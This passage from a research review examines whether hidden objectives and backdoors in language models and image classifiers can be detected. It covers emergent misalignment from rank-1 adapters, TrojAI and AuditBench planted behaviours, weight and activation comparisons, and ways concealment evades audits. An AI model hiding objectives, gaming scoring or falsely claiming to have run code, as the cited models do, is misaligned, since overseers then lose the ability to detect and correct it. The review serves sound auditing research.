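Tan, Du and Feng (2026) provide some support for this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition by imitation and by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also planted secret numbers in some training answers. Imitation stored 92 per cent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so never earned a reward for it. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to install a private codebook, but it may need very little capacity to strengthen a habit the model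 already shows occasionally.

### Which parameters to train

A special adapter isn't always necessary. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of random parameters recovered 95 per cent of the gap. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve as the number of parameters grew, across several kinds of task, model families and model sizes.

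Randomly chosen parameters do not always suffice, however. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compared training random parameters with training ones that a short preliminary test had marked as useful. The choice usually made little difference in imitation training, but it was decisive in reinforcement learning on models without instruction training. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 9.5 per cent on GSM8K before training. Training 10,000 random adapter parameters raised this to 9.8 per cent, while training 10,000 selected ones raised it to 64.2 per cent, slightly above the score from training the whole adapter.

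They attribute the difference to the training steps. In imitation learning, successive steps push the parameters in similar directions, so the changes to almost any subset add up to something useful. Successive steps in reinforcement learning point in nearly unrelated directions and cancel out for most parameters. The 13-parameter result therefore depends partly on starting from an instruction-trained model and moving along directions that already matter to it. The information needed to specify the selected parameters also has to be counted, as it does for directions chosen in hindsight. Identifying 10,000 parameters out of about 20 million takes roughly 12 bits each, unless the recipient can repeat the test that selected them.

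In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, checking which next token each version ranked first at each step of a solution. The two versions differed at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the original's top five. When the researchers substituted the trained model's choice at just those positions in the original model's solutions as it wrote them, the original matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. Random substitutions gave no improvement.

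They then trained a rank-32 adapter to copy the trained model's probabilities on 100 problems, and it reproduced the gain on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. The adapter had 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 19 to 34 million parameters, far more than 13, so this experiment gives only a loose upper bound on the size of the change.

### One adapter in one layer

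Updates about as small as those that improve arithmetic can also make a model behave badly across many subjects. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code began to advocate harming humans. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that one rank-1 adapter in a single layer was enough.

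Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, repeated this recipe with more controls. The adapter changed one matrix in the 24th layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It has one number for each of the matrix's 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns, or 18,944 in total. Epifano trained it on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations, then asked the model 56 general questions 20 times each. Another language model judged the answers. Averaged over three training runs, which differed by two percentage points, 28.5 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 0.45 per cent for the original model.

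The content of the advice caused much of the effect. Replacing half of the bad answers with correct ones cut the rate to 14.1 per cent, while deleting the same half left it at 26.3 per cent. A short round of further training on correct medical advice lowered a misaligned model's rate to 2.4 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent after the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. The rank-1 recipe also worked on a Gemma model, but it barely taught Qwen to cheat on tasks with exploitable scoring, so Epifano switched to a rank-32 adapter for that behaviour.

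Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the misalignment, using financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from a second round of bad advice. But this result depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The effect is therefore better established than how easily it reverses.

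In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and found that smaller adapters produced more misaligned answers, even though a larger adapter might seem to have more room for misbehaviour. With a rank-1 adapter, 10.4 per cent of all answers to eight general questions were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. In repeated runs, rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4 per cent and full fine-tuning averaged 0.3 per cent, while matching adapters trained on secure code stayed near 0.1 per cent.

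They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has. A larger update can encode the coding habit directly. As evidence, they took the activation direction associated with the persona from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

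The comparison of ranks used only one training run per rank, and the larger adapters also fitted the data better, so rank may not be the only cause. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no such pattern. With openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model did produce broad misalignment, at about 19 per cent. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the update with the least spare capacity carries the least risk.

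### Bits in the update and errors in the total

The table compares the size of these updates with the disagreement over how much an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. The update sizes assume 16 bits for every trained parameter.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 13 trained parameters | 208 |
| 100 randomly chosen parameters | 1,600 |
| Rank-1 adapter that causes broad misalignment | About 303,000 |
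| Rank-32 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 300 to 550 million |
| Gap between the highest and lowest capacity estimates | 22.5 billion |

The gap in the last row is about 108 million times the size of the 13-parameter update and 74,000 times the size of the misalignment adapter. To notice 208 extra bits in the total for an 8-billion-parameter model, an auditor would need to know that total to within 0.00000003 bits per parameter.

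Settling on one method of measuring capacity would not bring estimates close to this precision. Forcing the line that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements through the origin changes their estimate from 0.785 to 0.830 bits per parameter, a difference of 363 million bits for this model. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per parameter when they fully fine-tuned a small model for 16,000 steps, and 3.95 after 256,000. If the same increase applied to 8 billion parameters, it would add more than 7 billion bits.

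Estimates of used complexity and task demand add large errors of their own, and the update may not change used complexity in a predictable direction. Merging an adapter into a model slightly changes the values of its weights but not their number, and the merged model may be a little harder or a little easier to compress. A search by subtraction therefore fails for updates of this size, and would still fail if the estimates were a thousand times more precise.

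None of these updates is a hidden objective. The misaligned models give harmful answers in ordinary tests, and concealment may need a larger update, as it did for the *AuditBench* models, which had a second adapter. But concealment can also be easy to produce. Epifano cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing harmless data into the training set removed the misalignment on standard questions, but prompts resembling the harmful training examples could still bring it out.

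### The ability is bigger than the update

The 208 bits and the 1,861 numbers leave out the frozen pretrained weights, so they don't measure the full size of mathematical reasoning or paraphrase recognition. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training only had to change the style, perhaps by making the answers longer. This fits well with Akgül and colleagues' finding that the original model already ranked the right tokens highly, and with the finding in *Bits That Count* that a few bits from a single example, measured by excess description length, can be enough to unlock an existing ability.

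A hidden objective installed by a small update also relies on knowledge the model already had, so it uses more capacity than the update alone. Measuring that larger amount doesn't help to detect the objective, because a clean model needs nearly all of the same knowledge for its ordinary work. Subtracting the clean model's capacity from the suspect model's removes this shared knowledge and leaves only the small update.

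### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for changes directly, without estimating capacity totals. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what changed. If someone has merged a single rank-1 adapter, the difference is zero in every matrix but one, and in that matrix every row is a multiple of the same row, apart from rounding. The subtraction therefore exposes a 303,000-bit change that no estimate of capacity could reveal.

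Finding a change in a model is easier than interpreting it, particularly if the developer retrained all the weights for legitimate reasons. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing activations can help with interpretation. The researchers ran a model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words. They also added it to the model's activations during text generation, which exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

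The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, six of them with emergent misalignment. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, which probably arose because the training examples were all alike. The mixing sometimes also weakened the behaviour, but an attacker may be able to avoid this, since half of Epifano's training data was ordinary conversation and the models still became broadly misaligned.

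The small size of these updates can itself be turned into a test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should need fewer trainable parameters to show it openly. They fine-tuned models on examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a random fraction p of the available parameters, and calculated

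recovery = score with fraction p trained / score with all of them trained

In each of five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, one model had a planted behaviour and the other did not. Training 5 per cent of the parameters brought out the behaviour more strongly in the model that had it. Ten attempts to expose the behaviour by prompting had failed to tell the two models in each pair apart. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were built on, using training examples that were related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it.

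A second comparison used a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. For the false claims, training 5 per cent of an adapter recovered 64 per cent of the effect of training all of it. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model, it recovered none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the paired one, because those two behaviours may be harder to teach to any model that has had safety training.

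The test worked only for some values of p, mostly between 3 and 25 per cent. If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour equally well. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The test also needs examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect something in particular before running it.

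## Experiments on models with planted hidden behaviour

Measuring excess capacity use directly would not require an auditor to suspect a particular behaviour first, because any surplus would show up, whatever its purpose. The TrojAI programme came closest to trying this. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the programme's evaluations, asked whether a network uses more of its capacity when it contains a backdoor. The final report by Reese and colleagues includes two of the NIST studies.

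### Counting the states of a small network

The first study used tiny networks that learn to separate blue dots from orange dots on a flat surface. To plant a trojan, the researchers chose a patch inside one colour's region and gave the dots there the other colour's label. They then compared a network trained on the altered pattern with one trained on the clean pattern.

To measure how much of a layer each network used, they turned each unit's output into 1 if it was positive and 0 if it was not. A layer of eight units then produces a string such as 01101000 for each dot, which they call a state. There are 2^8 = 256 possible states. The ideal for comparison is a layer that gives each colour half of the states and uses them all equally often. For eight units and two colours, their measure works out as

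inefficiency = 7 − H

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the states that dots of one colour produce. If the blue dots are spread evenly over four states, H is 2 and the inefficiency is 5. If they are spread over eight states, it falls to 4. The researchers expected a trojan to make the network use more states for the colour whose territory contained the patch, which would lower the inefficiency for that colour.

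The experiment compared clean and trojaned networks with six hidden layers of eight units, using only clean dots. With the patch in blue territory, subtracting the trojaned network's inefficiency from the clean network's gave a difference above 0.454 for blue and below −0.702 for orange. The trojaned network therefore used the equivalent of at least 37 per cent more states for blue, as expected, but about 38 per cent fewer for orange. So the experiment does not show that a backdoored network uses more of its capacity overall.

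Retraining the same network from different random starts gave inefficiencies with a standard deviation of about 0.46. The difference between two separately trained networks includes this noise twice, so its standard deviation is about 0.65. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, two clean networks would differ by 0.454 or more about half the time, and by 0.702 or more over a quarter of the time.

The result of enlarging the patch is harder to dismiss. When the researchers made it 2.25 times larger, the differences grew by similar factors, 2.37 for blue and 2.24 for orange. A real effect would produce this pattern, but with so much noise, such a close match must be partly luck. Repeating the comparison with many pairs of networks would settle whether the effect is real.

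On a harder pattern of two interlocking spirals, the differences were about −0.034 and 0.035, smaller than the change of about 0.1 that comes from redrawing the dots from the same pattern. The researchers attribute the small differences to the spiral's complexity, which leaves the network less inefficient to begin with. This fits badly with the idea that a backdoor is easier to detect when the task uses up the network's capacity. But the spiral trojan also had four patches spread over both colours, so the pattern may not be the only reason the differences were small.

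The set-up was also easier than a real audit, because clean dots can land inside the patch, whereas a real trigger almost never appears in test data. The researchers acknowledge that the trojaned network might misclassify some of those dots, in which case an ordinary accuracy test could reveal the problem.

### Four image classifiers out of 1,008

The second study applied the idea to image classifiers that recognise invented traffic signs. One round of the TrojAI competition had supplied 1,008 of these classifiers, half with backdoors and all more than 99 per cent accurate. The NIST researchers examined four in detail, one clean and three backdoored. All four used the same large design, ResNet101, and distinguished 17 signs. In two of the backdoored models the triggers were photo filters that change the colours of the whole image, and in the third they were small coloured polygons.

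The layers in these networks have too many possible states to list. One layer has 64 channels and produces a 64-bit state at each of 56 × 56 positions in an image, so each position has about 18 billion billion possible states. The researchers recorded 5.4 million different states from 2,500 images of one sign. They divided the entropy of the recorded states by the maximum, 64 bits, to get a utilisation figure.

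That figure depends heavily on the number of images. The 2,500 images give 7.84 million readings at this layer. The entropy of that many readings cannot exceed 22.9 bits, so utilisation cannot exceed 36 per cent, however fully the network uses the layer. Using more images would raise this limit without changing the network.

The overall spread of utilisation was about the same in all four models. The backdoored models had some values that the clean model lacked, such as those between 29.5 and 31.5 per cent, which came from a few early layers. There was only one clean model, so it is unclear whether others would also lack these values. The models had also learned different sets of signs, so the researchers could not compare their utilisation sign by sign.

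The researchers also compared a sign in a clean model with the same sign under a colour filter in backdoored models. Utilisation in the first layers was about 10 percentage points lower for the filtered images, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They attribute this to the filter reducing the range of colours, so that the images produce fewer states. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity the backdoor uses, and an auditor could not make it without knowing the trigger.

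The researchers compared the patterns by eye and did not test utilisation as a detector. They concluded that changes in utilisation could become "a coarse indicator of tampering". Measuring one model took about 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory. These requirements are high, but they would not have prevented a test on a few dozen of the other 1,004 models.

### Telling backdoored models apart by their weights

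Most of TrojAI's work on weights did not try to measure capacity. The teams trained a program on many networks labelled clean or backdoored, and it learned which features of the weights distinguished the two. Reese and colleagues report that this worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones. They explain this with the "wiggle room" argument that surplus parameters dilute the traces of a backdoor.

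The linear classifier that Huster and colleagues built in 2024 shows how well the approach can work. Most of the networks in the competition began as copies of the same pretrained model, so the method first subtracts that model's weights. It then rescales each group of weights, keeps the 25 groups and 1,000 individual weights that best separate the labelled examples, multiplies each by a coefficient, and sums the results to get a score. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

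| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Acting in a simulated environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models came from a different mix of data and triggers than the labelled examples, and the classifier did hardly better than guessing. The best competing method in that round searched for the trigger itself. The classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design, which an auditor of a new language model will not have.

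It also performed poorly at first on networks trained from random starting weights. Two such networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so the same position in the list of weights can correspond to different units in different networks. Sorting the weights within each group by size removes this problem. For one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

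Huster and colleagues found some support for the wiggle-room argument in a round of language tasks. On question answering, the hardest of these tasks for their method, the classifier did better on two simpler designs than on the more complex RoBERTa. But these designs differ in more than spare capacity, and the image results show no such pattern. In round 11, the AUC was 0.96 for MobileNet, a small model designed to run on phones, and 1.00 and 0.98 for two larger designs. A proper test would vary the size of one design while keeping the task, trigger and training fixed.

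BAIT, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, can detect backdoors in large models. It searches for text that a language model seems unusually likely to produce, and it got a perfect AUC on a round of backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. So even if spare capacity hides backdoors from statistics of the weights, a search of the model's behaviour may still find them.

### Fitting the model to the task

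Huster and colleagues use the wiggle-room argument to suggest a defence, which they call unexplored. Developers could ensure that a model has little more capacity than its task requires, which would make a backdoor easier to notice.

Measuring how much capacity a task demands might help with a model such as a traffic-sign classifier, which has a fixed task and a clear standard of accuracy. Developers would still have to find the smallest network that training can produce for the task. Reese and colleagues warn that shrinking a finished network by pruning or rounding its weights can create patterns that look like a backdoor or hide the traces of a real one.

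It is hard to see what matching a general-purpose language model's capacity to its task would mean, since the task has no limit. Such a model may already be too small for its task, but that would not keep a backdoor out. A 303,000-bit update, the size of the adapter that caused broad misalignment, takes up about 0.001 per cent of what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The update could displace a few obscure facts without anyone noticing.

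A more practical idea from TrojAI is to compare a suspect model with smaller or simpler copies of itself. One of the programme's more successful methods for cases with little data was to train several "student" networks to imitate the suspect, then compare their weights with the suspect's using the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the suspect had a backdoor, its weights differed from the students'. This may be because students that never see the trigger learn only the ordinary task. If so, the comparison roughly measures how much capacity the suspect uses beyond what that task needs, and the students serve as a substitute for the clean model that an auditor lacks.

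### The size and content of an update

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can measure the update alone. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) does this for rank-16 adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It calculates 19 statistics from each adapter's weights, including the overall size of the changes and how concentrated they are in a few directions. Simple measures of size perfectly separated the backdoored adapters in its collection from the clean ones.

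This is much better than the result for whole networks, where average weight size separated backdoored image classifiers from clean ones no better than chance. One likely reason is that an adapter leaves out the pretrained weights, which would otherwise obscure the difference. But longer training or more varied data can also make an update larger, so a threshold set on adapters from one training recipe may not work for another.

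The alternative is to examine what the update does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 270M to write code. In some versions, a secret phrase made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, without running either model, and listed the words that the change affected most. A language model then read this one-page list and a short description of what the update was supposed to do.

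The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. The page did not indicate the size of the update, so detection relied entirely on content. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new address, the language model flagged none of the 47. Deleting the same number of other rows made almost no difference.

The method flagged none of the 48 adapters with backdoors. It also missed all 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the address. Comparing the models' outputs on six ordinary tasks took little compute and worked better, finding 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. A simple rule-based script did about as well as the language model when given the same page.

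An earlier experiment by Bulut shows how much a clean reference can help. Given the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, a language model picked out the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each fine-tune on its own, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

### What "residual rank" measures

All of these experiments look for a backdoor while it is inactive. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) instead measures models while they give false answers. Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to answer simple questions wrongly if the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. A second GPT-2, the "naive liar", learned to give the same wrong answers but not the correct ones.

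For each prompt, a layer's activations form a table with one row per token and one column per unit. The table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the activations extend along each of its main perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. Nyoma defines

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

and averages it over the layers. A residual rank of 0.165 means that 16.5 per cent of the total lies outside the eight strongest directions.

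| Model | Correct answer, no trigger | False answer after trigger | Naive liar, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

Nyoma interprets the higher figure as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and its output, but prompt length may be a simpler explanation. Only the prompts in the middle column contain a trigger, which makes them longer. A table with L rows has at most L nonzero singular values, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer always has a residual rank of zero. If all the singular values were equal, the residual rank of a longer prompt would be 1 − 8/L, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.33 for 12. Real singular values are far from equal, but for short questions, a few extra tokens could still account for much of the gap. The nearly identical figures in the two columns without a trigger are consistent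 with this.

Nyoma tested the effect of length in a different experiment. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave false answers as part of a role-play, and Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until they were as long as the role-play prompts. Padding raised the honest figure from 0.160 to 0.179, still below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher for all 20 facts. The number of tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, but their variety might be, since repeating a word adds fewer new directions to the activations than a paragraph of instructions does.

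Uncertainty may also raise the figure. In the same Qwen model, honest mistakes had a higher residual rank than correct answers, though lies were clearly separate from both in a Phi-3 model. A better control for the GPT-2 experiment would include the trigger word, or another word of the same length, in all three kinds of prompt.

Even if the effect is real, residual rank measures how spread out a model's activations are for one prompt, much as the participation ratio does for a set of inputs. It does not measure how much of its capacity the model uses. The first two columns of the table come from the same weights, so the model's used complexity is the same in both. An auditor could use residual rank only after finding a prompt that makes the model lie. Nyoma's models lied because of a trigger, an instruction or a game, and the study does not show whether lies that serve a model's own learned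 goal would look the same.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is a better test of whether a method can find hidden behaviour in a modern language model. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained each model on either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to stop the model from confessing to it. They also released versions based on the smaller Qwen3-14B.

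To compare auditing methods, researchers let an AI agent chat with each model and, in most set-ups, gave it one additional tool. The agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that examine or alter the model's activations helped less. One that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

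None of the 13 set-ups included an estimate of intrinsic dimension, description length or any other measure of capacity. The closest work on these models is the limited-parameter fine-tuning that Kane and colleagues tried on seven of the Qwen versions. This method resembles the intrinsic-dimension experiments, but it does not estimate how much of its capacity a model uses. It distinguished the seven versions from the original Qwen model most clearly when 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's parameters could change. Kane and colleagues had chosen models whose behaviour already differed clearly from the original's, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviour.

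A capacity measure would face two problems on AuditBench. First, the behaviours were trained in with rank-64 adapters, which have 64 times as many parameters per matrix as the adapter that caused broad misalignment but are still small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model. Second, a measure that distinguished these models from the original might be detecting the training against confessions, or the thousands of ordinary conversations in some of the training data, rather than the hidden behaviours. A fair comparison would need control models with the same amount of harmless training.

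No published study appears to have tested whether a capacity measure can find hidden objectives in a leading commercial model. The largest models in Kane and colleagues' experiments had 35 billion parameters and freely available weights.

### Planted and acquired behaviour

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer when scoring a detector. But they tend to keep only the models in which the planting worked. In TrojAI's language-model round, each trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and in the worst case a detector with a previously perfect score did no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made little difference. A behaviour that arises by accident has not been selected for reliability,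 and may appear only occasionally.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. On AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less on those trained on conversations. Reese and colleagues note that backdoors were much easier to find when all the models came from one source, because subtracting the source exposed the change. An objective that formed gradually during the original training would have no clean earlier version to subtract.

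A backdoor should raise the complexity a model uses, but scheming might not, because a hidden goal can take the place of an honest one. Even if the measure worked on backdoors, that would therefore be weak evidence that it could find a schemer.

Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while comparable Qwen and OLMo models do not. Kane and colleagues found that training 15 to 25 per cent of an adapter's parameters on examples of distress was enough to bring the behaviour out fully in Gemma but not in the other two. In a separate comparison within Gemma, 5 per cent was enough for distress, while answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds took at least 25 per cent. So at least one way of counting parameters can detect a tendency that arose in ordinary training. But the tendency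 was already known, and the model was not concealing it.

Ordinary training also produces false alarms. TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged clean image models because the models had learned accidental shortcuts. These flags count as errors in benchmarks where every model is either deliberately altered or supposedly clean, although an overseer might well want to know about the shortcuts.
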